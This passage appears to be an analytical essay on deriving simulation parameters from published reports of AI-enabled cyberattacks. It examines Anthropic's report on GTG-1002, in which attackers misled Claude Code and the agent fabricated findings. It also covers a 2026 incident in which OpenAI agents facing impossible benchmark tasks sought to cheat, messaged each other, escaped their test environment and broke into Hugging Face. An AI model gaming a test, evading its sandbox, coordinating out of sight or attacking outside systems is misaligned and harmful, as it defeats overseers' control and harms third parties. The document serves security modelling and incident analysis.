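# Using published incident reports to set the parameters of simulated AI-enabled cyberattacks

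## From a sentence in a report to a number in a simulation

An incident report is a published account of a real break-in to computer systems. It may come from the victim, a security firm, a government agency or, now that AI agents carry out much of the work in some intrusions, the company whose model the attacker used. In September 2025, for example, a probably Chinese espionage group known as GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, according to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacker behaviour. Researchers who simulate cyberattacks use such reports to estimate how fast the attacker worked, how many systems the attacker reached and how often an attempt succeeded. Each of these becomes a parameter in the simulation, meaning a number, range or distribution that determines how the simulated attacker or defender behaves.

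People write incident reports to warn defenders, not to provide parameters for simulations. "Thousands of requests" may be a peak, an average or a total. "Within hours" leaves the starting point unspecified. Two modellers can therefore read the same sentence and program attackers whose speeds differ by a factor of fifty, as an example below shows.

### Why simulate, and why from public reports

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on live intrusions. *Simulation in Cybersecurity* (Serena, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 135 papers with simulation experiments. Most of the experiments start from a known weakness and estimate how much damage an attack would do, or test whether a countermeasure would reduce it. Others generate artificial attack data to train detectors. Researchers also use simulators to test automated defenders, because a learning agent cannot practise against real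 intruders on a working company network (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*).

The victim's own logs would be the best source for setting a simulation's parameters, but outsiders seldom get them. Their form also determines what analysts can later extract, as *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) notes in its survey of how organisations produce threat intelligence, which lists attack timelines and descriptions of behaviour among the usual products. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, started from incident responders' anonymised dataset, but still replayed the incidents in controlled cloud environments because production data is sensitive. Researchers without that access turn to published accounts. *Signals and Symptoms* (2025), which presents a dataset of attacks on railway control systems, built a scenario from threat reports on past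 incidents and ran it on a test platform to produce the missing evidence.

Public reports are a small and uneven sample of attacks. In its design paper for the ATT&CK catalogue, MITRE says that "the vast majority of incidents discovered are not reported publicly", and undiscovered incidents are missing too. Parameters taken from these reports therefore reflect only attacks that someone noticed and chose to make public.

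### Three kinds of simulation and the inputs they need

Serena and colleagues cite a scheme that sorts cyberattack simulations by purpose into tactical, strategic and impact simulations. When working from an incident report, sorting them by the input they need is more useful, because the same sentence in a report can be essential to one simulation and useless to another.

The simplest kind is a probability model of attack stages. The modeller divides an attack into steps, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and taking data, and gives each step a probability of success. If $p_i$ is the probability of completing stage $i$ given that the earlier stages succeeded, the chance of reaching the goal is

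$$P(\text{goal}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Three stages with success rates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 give an overall success rate of 0.1, or one success in ten attempts. Multiplying that rate by the number of attempts per year gives the expected number of successful attacks per year. If the model also includes a duration for each stage and a reaction time for the defender, it can estimate how often the attacker finishes before the defender reacts. Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so modellers usually use Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated distributions and looking at the spread of results. A stage model needs success rates, durations and numbers of attempts, but not the layout of the victim's network.

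A simulated network, by contrast, needs that layout and much more. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from 25 practitioners on building one. Its list of inputs includes the connections between machines, the role of each machine, the behaviour of ordinary users, the attacker's goals and techniques, and the duration of each action. Duration is hard to represent because most such simulators advance in steps, which are usually assumed to be equally long, whereas real actions overlap and take anything from seconds to minutes or longer. Before using a reported rate of ten attempts a second, the modeller has to decide how much real time one step represents.

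An audit by Rice and colleagues shows how much a defender's measured performance depends on the attacker's settings. They studied CAGE Challenge 4, a widely used contest in which trained software agents defend a simulated company network against a scripted attacker. The script is a table of probabilities for the attacker's next action. For example, on a machine where the attacker has an ordinary user's access and has not yet scanned the surrounding network, it tries to gain full control with probability 0.50 and otherwise goes on scanning. Rice and colleagues wrote a second attacker by hand. They raised that 0.50 to 0.90, made several similar changes, and made the attacker favor returning to machines it already controlled. They kept the network and the defenders the same. The average loss of one leading defender, KEEP, rose from 187 points to 1,116, and that of another, H-MARL, rose from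 136 to 843.

The last kind, a replay on real machines, runs actual attack steps on test computers. In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process, using a language model to turn 11 reports from South Korea's internet security agency, averaging 41.5 pages, into sequences of commands. An operator still had to write an environment specification for the test network, with addresses, operating system versions, installed software and user accounts. With the best of four language models, and after automatic repairs, about 84% of the steps executed successfully, but the runs covered only about 52% of the techniques in the reports. In a replay, each step either works or fails on the test machines, so the modeller needs no success probability. The order of actions matters a great deal. The replay tool sets the pace, so the pace is no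 evidence of how fast the original attacker moved.

Some projects use both simulated and real networks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a defender that was trained in a simulated network and then tested on a real one. A software layer translated real events into the simulator's terms and the defender's decisions into commands for the real network.

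### A common vocabulary without rates

Before comparing numbers from two reports, a modeller has to know whether both reports counted the same behaviour. The usual reference for this is ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of what attackers do. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that MITRE began it in 2013 to document the behaviour of advanced intruders in Windows networks. MITRE's *Get Started* defines a tactic as the reason for an action (such as discovering information), a technique as the way of achieving it, and a procedure as the specific form that a particular attacker used. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks in version 20, which came out on 13 October 2026 and adds techniques that involve AI.

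ATT&CK names attackers' behaviours without measuring them. The 2020 edition of the design paper lists every field in a technique's entry, including name, tactic, platform, required permissions, data sources and ways to detect it. There is no field for how fast attackers perform the technique, how long it takes or how often it works. The entry for the GTG-1002 campaign has the same gap. It contains 26 techniques and sub-techniques, each with a sentence on its use. The sentence under "Network Service Discovery" describes how the attacker used Claude Code to list internal services such as databases and administration pages, but not how many services, over what period or with what success. A modeller can use the entry to decide which actions the simulated attacker should have available, but has to get every rate from another source.

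MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has tried to estimate one missing quantity, how often attackers use each technique, from more than a million security events over 26 months. Its analysts warn that the data cover only events that somebody found, so a technique may seem to spread when defenders have just become better at spotting it. They also call the labelling partly subjective. If an intruder uses a stolen account to run a script in PowerShell, a Windows command tool, one analyst may file the event under the script and another under the account, so the count for each technique depends partly on who labelled the events.

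### The conversion procedure

Take an invented sentence, from an invented report by a company whose AI model an attacker misused:

> In the six hours after first access, the agent tried to log in to more than 1,200 internal systems, at peak several per second, and succeeded on 48.

Seven steps turn it into parameters.

1. Copy the claim word for word, with the report's date and version, since publishers correct their reports. Then split it. The sentence holds four claims: a duration (six hours), a count of systems tried (more than 1,200), a speed (several per second) and a count of successes (48).

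2. Identify the vantage point, meaning what the report's author could observe. A model provider sees the instructions to its model, the commands the model issued and the output that came back. It is therefore a good witness to the 1,200 systems. It is a weaker one to the 48, because the model may have misread a response as a success, and it cannot see anything the attacker did with other tools. A victim's logs would have the opposite strengths.

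3. Fix the unit, the clock and the denominator. The unit here is systems tried and not login attempts, of which there may have been several per system. The clock starts at first access and includes any idle time. The denominator, the number of opportunities against which to count the successes, is the 1,200 systems the agent tried. The network may have contained 10,000.

4. Decide whether each figure is a peak, a mean, a total or a bound. "More than 1,200" is a lower bound on a total, while "several per second" is a peak. The sentence contains no mean, but division supplies one: 1,200 systems in six hours is 200 an hour, or one every 18 seconds. A modeller who took "several" as three and ran the attacker at that speed throughout would have it try 64,800 systems in six hours, 54 times the count in the report.

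5. Write a range. Someone who had counted 1,300 would probably have written "about 1,300", and "six hours" could be anything from five and a half to six and a half. That gives 185 to 236 systems an hour. The range covers only the vagueness of the wording. To represent other intrusions, with other networks and other attackers, the modeller has to go much wider, perhaps 50 to 1,000 an hour, and nothing in the sentence supports those two numbers.

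6. Add a provenance label: reported, inferred or assumed. The 48 successes are reported. The 200 an hour is inferred, since it takes a division and a decision to count idle time. The range from 50 to 1,000 is assumed.

7. Record what would change the number. If a later version of the report made clear that 1,200 was the number of login attempts, at three per system, the agent would have tried only 400 systems, and its success rate would triple from 4% to 12%.

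The finished record might look like this:

| Parameter | Central value | Range for this intrusion | Range for other intrusions | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems tried per hour, mean, idle time included | 200 (inferred) | 185–236 (inferred) | 50–1,000 (assumed) | A log of the agent's active hours |
| Share of tried systems opened | 4% (inferred) | 3.7–4% (inferred) | 1–15% (assumed) | The victim's login records |
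| Peak speed | "several per second" (reported) | 2–9 per second (inferred) | none given | A count for the busiest minute |

A textbook confidence interval is not appropriate for the 4%, because logins on one network are not independent. For 48 successes in 1,200 independent trials, the interval would run from about 2.9% to 5.1%. But a single reused password may have opened 30 of the 48 systems, in which case the sentence is evidence more about one lucky find than about 1,200 trials.

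The vantage point is probably the easiest of the seven steps for modellers to skip, and it can change a figure substantially. *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2023), by the security-data research firm Cyentia, compared 22 public sources of statistics on ATT&CK techniques and found that they differed greatly in what they could observe and what they measured. Firms that respond to incidents or manage security for clients reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automated sensor data or open publications. More than a third of all techniques appeared in none of the 22 sources. Attackers may rarely use those techniques, or the sources may be unable to detect them, and it is unclear from the data which explanation is right.

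Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show the same effect under controlled conditions in *APTInvestBench*, a benchmark for AI agents that investigate intrusions. They built attack scenarios with logs, then removed some of the logs. The full set was enough to establish 97.3% of the attack actions in their main study. Logs from the individual machines alone were enough for 85.3%, and network logs alone for 37.3%. An investigator with only network logs could write an honest report and still miss most of what the attacker did.

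### From the range to a conclusion

A simple model shows how the ranges affect a result. Suppose the defender cuts off the attacker one hour after first access and can tolerate losing up to ten systems. If the attacker tries 200 systems an hour with a 4% success rate, they get into eight, so one hour seems fast enough.

Sensitivity analysis tests how much such an output changes when the model's inputs or structure change. With the success rate held at 4%, the conclusion reverses at a break-even speed of 250 systems an hour, when the attacker opens its tenth system within the hour. The range for this intrusion, 185 to 236, is entirely below that speed, but the assumed range for other intrusions extends both below and above it. The sentence therefore supports "one hour would have been enough here", but not "one hour is enough against AI-driven attackers".

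A Monte Carlo run over the wide ranges also requires a choice of distribution for each input, which is easy to overlook. If every speed between 50 and 1,000 an hour is equally likely, and so is every success rate between 1% and 15%, the attacker opens more than ten systems in about 85% of runs. A modeller could just as reasonably assume that a speed between 50 and 100 is as likely as one between 500 and 1,000, which gives equal ratios, rather than equal differences, equal probability. Treating both inputs this way lowers the share to about 45%. Because the result changes while the evidence and end points stay the same, the shape of the distribution also needs a provenance label, in this case "assumed".

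### Provenance labels in published models

The clearest published model for such labels is APTInvestBench. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a skilled group that tries to stay inside a network for a long time. Wang and colleagues screened 6,217 reports on such groups and built 56 scenarios from a selection of them. Each scenario file separates three kinds of information. Reported behaviour determines the scope of the incident and the order of the attacker's actions. Configured environment details supply the machines, user names, addresses, file locations and timing, often because the original report had redacted them. Generated context adds whatever else a computer would have recorded, such as the start of a program before that program opens a connection. Wang and colleagues write that the generated details make a reconstruction concrete "without adding historical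 facts".

The separation matters most for timing, which is one of the configured details. The attacks in the 56 scenarios last between 64 minutes and just under 24 hours, with a median of 173 minutes. The order of events comes from incident reports, but these durations come from the benchmark's own settings. It would therefore be a mistake to use the median as a typical time to goal (the time from a stated starting event to a stated result), even though it appears in a table headed by the names of real espionage groups. Hicks and colleagues note that groups of this kind may enter a network months or years before they strike.

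The number of actions needs similar care. Wang and colleagues revised one scenario, based on a 2019 intrusion by the group APT27, from nine attacker actions to thirteen. They left the log records unchanged and only moved the points where one action ended and the next began. An attack speed computed from that count would have risen by 44%.

Even for this benchmark, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that provenance tags for individual fields "remain incomplete". A user can therefore tell that timing in general is configured, but cannot always check where a particular value came from.

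Turner, Guidetti and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception*, went about it differently, with one table row per parameter. Their model predicts whether an attacker will engage with a decoy, a fake system that defenders set up as a trap. It computes a score,

$$(B - S) - R(E - D)$$

where $B$ is the attacker's belief that the target is worth attacking, $S$ is scepticism, $E$ is experience with decoys, $D$ is how convincing the decoy is, and $R$ is the amount of reconnaissance. A positive score means that the attacker engages. For each variable the table gives the studies it came from, the reasoning and the range. Scepticism, for instance, runs from 0.1 to 0.6 on the strength of the Tularosa study, an experiment in which human attackers who had been told about decoys behaved more warily than those who had not. Few models document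 their inputs this openly, and the openness is what allows a reader to find the problems.

One problem is that the table has no rule for turning observations into numbers. Greater wariness in one group is a reason to give that group a higher $S$, but not a reason to choose 0.6 over 0.4. All five ranges count as inferred in the table's own terms, but under the stricter labels above, their end points are assumed. The table also contradicts the text on reconnaissance. The text limits $R$ to values between 0 and 1 so that it never amplifies the other terms, but the table gives it a range of 1.1 to 1.7, which means it always amplifies them.

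The most consequential discrepancy is between the table of scenarios and the text that reports their results. For the attackers who knew about the decoys, the text uses $B = 0.75$, $S = 0.35$, $D = 0.8$, $E = 0.9$ and $R = 1.5$. These values give a score of 0.25, and 97.08% of attackers engaged in the Monte Carlo simulation. The table lists the same scenario with $B = 0.6$, $S = 0.6$, $D = 0.7$, $E = 0.7$ and $R = 1.4$. Those values give a score of exactly zero, and only about half of the attackers would engage if the scores were spread symmetrically around zero.

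Turner and colleagues regard the 97% as consistent with the original experiment, where informed participants "still engaged with decoys at high rates". That phrase gives no percentage and would fit 80% equally well, so it cannot show that 97% is right. They describe the exercise as preliminary and leave a dedicated sensitivity analysis to future work.

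## The Anthropic report on GTG-1002: attack speed and human involvement

Almost every published number about the GTG-1002 campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a 13-page report by the company whose model the attackers used. The report contains few figures. Two of them, the speed of the attack and the share of the work that people did, have since appeared in news articles, a congressional letter and research papers. Both need a good deal of work before they can be used as simulation parameters.

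### The campaign

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The attackers targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They had built a program that split each attack into small tasks, gave them to several instances of Claude Code and tracked the results. The instances used common open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

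The report divides the campaign into six phases. People began by choosing the targets and misleading Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses and tested them, collected credentials and used them to reach further systems, and extracted and sorted data. The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others. People had to approve the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to move through a network, and the final choice of data to take. A modeller can use the order of the phases and the approval points almost unchanged. These are also among the report's better-supported claims, because Anthropic can see the instructions to Claude better than it can see other parts of the campaign.

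Anthropic notes that it could see only the attackers' use of Claude, so its report doesn't cover anything that happened after they stopped using the model. This may leave out a lot, because Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations. The report gives no count of systems reached or data taken, and any such count would be a lower bound.

The success rate is also imprecise. A commentary in SC Media interprets "a handful" of the 30 targets as roughly 10–17%, or three to five organisations. If the number was four, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 4% to 31%. Anthropic also cut the campaign short, so any target the attackers were still mapping when they lost their accounts counts as a failure. The figure therefore covers only successes before the disruption and probably understates what the same attackers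 would have achieved otherwise.

### A misprint and a peak

Anthropic's web summary, published alongside the full report on 13 November 2025, originally said the AI made "thousands of requests per second". A correction dated 14 November changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Smith (2025) quoted the corrected wording that morning in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case*, but anyone who had copied the sentence the day before had a much higher rate.

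If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000 and "multiple" means two to nine, the originally reported speed was a thousand times the corrected one. The correction also changed "thousands" from a rate to a count.

The corrected version is still only a peak. Suppose the count was 5,000 and the rate three a second. Then

$$\frac{5{,}000 \text{ requests}}{3 \text{ requests per second}} \approx 1{,}667 \text{ seconds} \approx 28 \text{ minutes}$$

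The wording allows for anything from 2,000 requests at nine a second, which would take less than four minutes, to 9,000 at two a second, which would take 75 minutes. The full report describes these rates as "sustained" but gives no duration. It also uses "thousands" only for peak activity, so the total for the campaign is unknown. A modeller therefore cannot calculate the mean request rate by dividing the thousands by the length of the campaign, because that would leave out requests made outside the peak.

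The group's working hours put a rough ceiling on how many requests it could make in a week. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the usage logs in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group mostly operated from nine to six and took weekends off, which comes to 45 of the 168 hours in a week. At the peak rate of three requests a second, it would make 486,000 requests in those hours, an average of 0.8 a second over the whole week. A simulated attacker that runs at the peak rate day and night would make 1.8 million.

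A more realistic model has the attacker working in bursts. If the attacker sends requests at a peak rate $p$ for a fraction $d$ of the time, and sends few enough at other times to ignore, the mean rate is $p \times d$. With $p$ at three requests a second, the mean is about 2,900 requests an hour if $d$ is 0.27 (the peak rate throughout working hours) and 108 if $d$ is 0.01. The report supports a $p$ of two to nine requests a second, which counts as inferred under the labels used earlier. It gives no basis for inferring $d$, so any mean speed in a model of this campaign is an assumption.

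The peak also combines the work of many agents. Thirty agents that each make one request every ten seconds together produce three requests a second. If each works on a different target, each target receives only one-thirtieth of the requests. A simulation of a single company's network needs the rate per target, but the report doesn't state how many targets Claude worked on at once, only that there were several.

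Anthropic argues that the attack's tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". The tempo does rule out a person typing each request, but a simple script working through a list could send requests to a model just as quickly. The tempo is therefore evidence of automation, but only weak evidence that the model, rather than the surrounding program, decided what to do next. The report's descriptions of the tasks, such as working out which stolen credentials opened which services, are better evidence of the model's autonomy.

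### Requests to a model are not actions on a network

Anthropic's report uses "requests" and "operations" interchangeably in its sentence about peak activity, but they are different units for a simulation. A request is a call to Anthropic's servers for the model's next output. That output may be a command that reaches the victim's network, but it may also be a summary of stolen files or a set of notes, which the victim's sensors would not detect. A single command can also start a scanner that contacts thousands of addresses.

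The conversion needs two more numbers:

$$v = r \times c \times n$$

Here $v$ is the number of events per second on the victim's network, $r$ is the number of requests per second to the model, $c$ is the share of requests that lead to a command against the network, and $n$ is the average number of network events per command. With three requests a second and half of them leading to a command, the victim sees 1.5 events a second if each command causes one event, and 1,500 if each command scans 1,000 addresses. Ordinary scanning tools reach such speeds without AI, so "thousands per second" would have been unremarkable if it referred to network probes.

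The report gives neither $c$ nor $n$, but its descriptions suggest that $c$ was well below one, since Claude spent part of its time analysing data and writing documentation. The value of $n$ is hard to establish from Anthropic's vantage point because it depends on what the attackers' tools did after receiving a command. The best place to find it is the victim's logs, so the action counts from the Hugging Face intrusion, discussed in the next section, are valuable. Without such logs, a modeller can use the GTG-1002 speed for a simulated model provider that watches for misuse, but not for a simulated company that watches its own network.

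### How much of the work people did

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently and that people contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". It does not define effort, which could be measured in hours, tasks, decisions or requests. These measures give different percentages for the same work.

For two worked examples in the report, Anthropic measures involvement by time, giving one range for how long Claude worked alone and another for how long people spent reviewing and approving. If $h$ is the human time and $a$ the AI time, the human share of the total time is $h/(h+a)$.

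| Example | AI time | Human time | Human share, widest range | Human share, short with short and long with long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14.3% | 3.2–4.0% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14.3% | 4.0–5.3% |

The human share of the time is lowest, at 0.8%, with two minutes of review after four hours of AI work, and highest, at 14.3%, with ten minutes after one hour. Longer runs probably leave more to review, so the last column seems the better guess. In that column, people account for about 3 to 5% of the time, well under the stated 10 to 20%.

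Counting steps instead of minutes puts the human share in both examples within Anthropic's range of 10 to 20%. The first example lists 14 steps by Claude and two by people (12.5% human), and the second lists nine and two (18.2%). This does not prove that Anthropic counted steps, but later testimony also suggests it did. Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified to Congress under oath in December 2025. In his written statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the 80 to 90% is Claude's share of "campaign tasks", and in the remaining tasks people reviewed Claude's output and directed it. In his spoken statement, it is Claude's share of the work "that previously required humans to do", which is another denominator. The full report gives tempo, request volumes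 and activity patterns as the basis for the estimate but shows no calculation.

The choice of measure matters most in a simulation where the attacker has a limited number of people. If people supply a share $s$ of the working time, one operator who does nothing else can keep $(1-s)/s$ AI runs going at once. At 4% that is 24 runs. A modeller who mistook the 10 to 20% for time and used 15% would allow fewer than six. Graham's "preliminary estimate" that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator can't settle which figure to use, because it compares the AI with the people it replaced and doesn't measure how many runs one person can supervise.

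These shares leave out preparation. Klein called building the framework the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". If all 30 targets went through both of the report's examples, at the middle of each time range, Claude would have worked for 195 hours and people for a little over nine, a human share of 4.5%. That assumption is generous to the AI. Adding 40 hours of programming raises the human share to 20%, and adding 160 hours, about a month's work for one person, raises it to 46%. Nobody outside the group knows how many hours preparation took. A simulation should count preparation separately, as a fixed number of hours that matters less as the attacker reuses the framework on more targets.

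### Approvals and waiting

Even a short review can cause a long delay. If Claude finishes a task at seven on a Friday evening and the operator returns at nine on Monday morning, a two-minute approval delays the next task by 62 hours. The operators' working hours may therefore have affected the length of an intrusion more than the AI's speed did. Graham testified that the operators also observed lunch breaks and Chinese national holidays. Klein's description comes from logs of Claude's use, so it also suggests that the AI mostly stopped when the operators went home.

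A simulation can best represent an approval as a gate that opens only during working hours, followed by a review of two to 20 minutes. The number of gates is less clear. The full report lists the three kinds of approval described above, while the web summary mentions "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", a figure absent from the full report. CyberScoop counted at least four human checks in Anthropic's diagram of the attack, and Klein described one of them as a review of the systems Claude had found, before it began testing them for weaknesses. In the full report's first example, people step in only after Claude has developed and tested a way in. These two accounts place the first gate at different points, so a careful modeller should simulate both.

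"Campaign" is also ambiguous, because Anthropic uses it for the whole operation and, in places, for the work against a single target. Four to six decisions across the whole operation would be very light supervision, whereas four to six per target would total 120 to 180 if every target went through all the phases. The actual total would be lower because most attempts failed. The per-target reading fits the examples better, since each has its own approval.

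### AI errors as wasted actions

Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. According to the full report, it "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The web summary uses "occasionally" for both kinds of error. Graham's written testimony uses "frequently" and adds cases in which Claude claimed a success it had not achieved. None of the three documents gives an error rate.

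Anthropic does not report what share of Claude's claims were false or explain why it omits this figure. The reason may be that, although Anthropic could have counted the claims, checking them is harder. A false claim shows up in the logs only if a later command fails or an operator objects. For example, a credential that nobody tried would look the same whether it was real or invented.

The simplest way to include the errors is to let $q$ be the share of claimed findings that are false. To get one genuine finding, the attacker must on average check

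$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

claimed ones. At a $q$ of 0.2 that is 1.25, at 0.5 it is 2, and at 0.8 it is 5. If producing and checking a claim takes 12 actions, the cost of one genuine finding rises from 15 actions to 24 and then to 60. These are wasted actions in the sense that they take time without advancing the attack.

At the same congressional hearing, Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, cited Stanford research in which 82% of the weaknesses an AI testing agent reported were valid, which would put $q$ at 0.18. But that was a different agent in an authorised test, and the figure covers weaknesses, not credentials or stolen documents. It is a reasonable low value for $q$, but the upper end of the range, perhaps 0.8, has to be assumed.

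The errors also have different effects. An invented password causes a failed login. An overstated finding takes up the operator's review time or leads the attacker to steal something worthless. A false claim of success is worse, because the framework may go on to the next phase and fail there for reasons that are hard to trace. A model with a single value for $q$ treats them all as lost time, which is acceptable for a first version if the modeller records the simplification.

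It is easy to count the errors twice. The handful of successes among 30 targets already reflects whatever harm the errors did, and the one to four hours in the first example presumably include time spent on false leads. A modeller who uses those figures and then adds a further penalty for wasted actions makes the attacker too weak. That penalty belongs in models that take their success rates or durations from somewhere else, such as tests with perfect feedback. Leaving the wasted actions out of the simulation is also a mistake, even though they achieve nothing for the attacker. A failed login with an invented password still appears in the victim's records and gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

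### Figures that the report does not contain

Anthropic's full report on GTG-1002 does not say how long any intrusion took from start to finish. It compares the operation with earlier misuse of Claude in scale and human involvement, but not in duration. It describes sessions "spanning multiple days", and Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. A VentureBeat article, however, states that campaigns of three to six months shrank to "24 to 48 hours". This claim may come from Klein's remark to VentureBeat that "what took months now takes days", but the remark contains no figures. A modeller who used the article's figures would make the attacker between 45 and 180 times as fast as a human team.

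| Figure in circulation | Where it appears | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months compressed to 24–48 hours | VentureBeat | No length for a whole intrusion |
| Several operations a second "sustained for hours" | VentureBeat | "Sustained", with no duration |
| Four organisations breached | VentureBeat | "A handful" |
| "10-15 skilled operators" needed for a traditional campaign | VentureBeat, as a quotation from the report | No such phrase in the report; about ten people, according to Klein and Graham |
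| At least 30 organisations breached | CyberScoop | Roughly 30 targeted, a handful breached |

The figure of four may well be right, since the article draws on interviews with Anthropic staff, but the modeller's records should attribute it to VentureBeat. The last row is an error in the article's opening, and using it would raise the success rate from around 13% to 100%. Anthropic's own wording is also inconsistent. Graham's written testimony mentions approximately 30 "systems" in one place and roughly 30 "entities" in another, though a single company can have thousands of systems.

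Experts can also misread the percentages. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who asked why the models "give these attackers what they want 90% of the time" when other users get refusals and nonsense. His question treats the AI's share of the work as a measure of how often it complied or succeeded. An AI could do 90% of the work and fail at most of it, and most of the attempts on these 30 targets failed.

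The same article raises the better question of whether the attackers would have succeeded more often with traditional methods. We cannot answer it from the report because there was no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI against similar targets. For the same reason, neither the success rate nor the estimate of a ten-person team measures uplift, the difference that AI makes to an attacker's results.

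### Whether anyone else can check the report

Security firms' reports of this kind usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none, and objections began within a day. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained about the omission and said the report described off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he suggested that Anthropic had left out the indicators to avoid being "called out". Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "marketing guff", and a consultant quoted in The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer received no answer to its requests for technical information.

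Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham repeated this under oath and named other leading AI developers among the recipients. This weakens the charge that Anthropic was hiding from scrutiny, since some outsiders could look for the same indicators, but it does not help modellers who did not receive them.

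Indicators would also verify less of the report than the argument suggests. A victim could use a list of addresses to confirm that the intrusion happened, date it and count the systems affected. But the victim's logs would not record whether a person or a model had issued a command, so they could not confirm the 80 to 90% figure. Confirming it would take data from Anthropic, such as hourly request counts and a sample of tasks labeled by who started each one. Jen Easterly, former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how often people had to intervene, where the model had hallucinated or how reliable its output was. Those details are closer to what a simulation needs.

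Much of what was published later repeats Anthropic's report without corroborating it. A letter from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025), which invited Anthropic's chief executive to testify, repeats the 30 targets and the 80 to 90% figure, and its footnotes cite only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article. MITRE's catalogue entry cites the same single reference for every technique it lists. *FragBench* (2026), a paper on attacks that intruders split into harmless-looking pieces, marks the campaign as "directly observed" in a table that includes the 80–90% figure. Anthropic directly observed the use of its model, but a reader could easily think the label also covers the victims' networks. A modeller who counted these as independent sources would give the estimate much too narrow a range. The testimony adds some support because a false statement under oath has consequences,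 but it comes from the same company. The SC Media commentary noted that no government intelligence agency had yet publicly confirmed the attribution to China.

Anthropic's reporting has since become easier to check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that it includes indicators of compromise. For the Russia-linked campaign, it also cites a Microsoft investigation of the same activity, so a modeller can compare what the two companies saw from different positions.

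## The Hugging Face intrusion: action counts and scope expansion

Three organisations have published detailed accounts of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They are the company whose AI agents carried out the attack, a team of outside investigators, and Hugging Face itself. Unlike Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, their accounts include a total number of actions, which gives an average speed, and a dated record of the systems the attackers reached.

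### An accident during an evaluation

The Hugging Face intrusion was an evaluation accident, not a criminal or state operation. The attackers were OpenAI's own agents, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to break in. On 7 July OpenAI restarted tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to turn a known software weakness into a working attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the tests involved tens of thousands of agents and that perhaps 30–40% of the benchmark's tasks had no solution of the required kind. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and began leaving messages for one another. They got out of their test environment and onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might hold useful information about the benchmark.

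The three accounts differ in when they were written and what evidence they used. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model was behind the attack, and followed it with a much fuller technical timeline on 27 July. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face had retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had taken over and used as a base. It matched those logs with records from its own platform. In its technical report, OpenAI used its internal records to date the main events to the minute.

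METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and the contents of the agents' message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face had described the intruder as a single "autonomous AI agent", which is how it would have looked from Hugging Face's network because the commands arrived through a shared base. METR took some technical details of the break-in from the two companies' timelines, so its account does not independently confirm those details.

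### One count, several speeds

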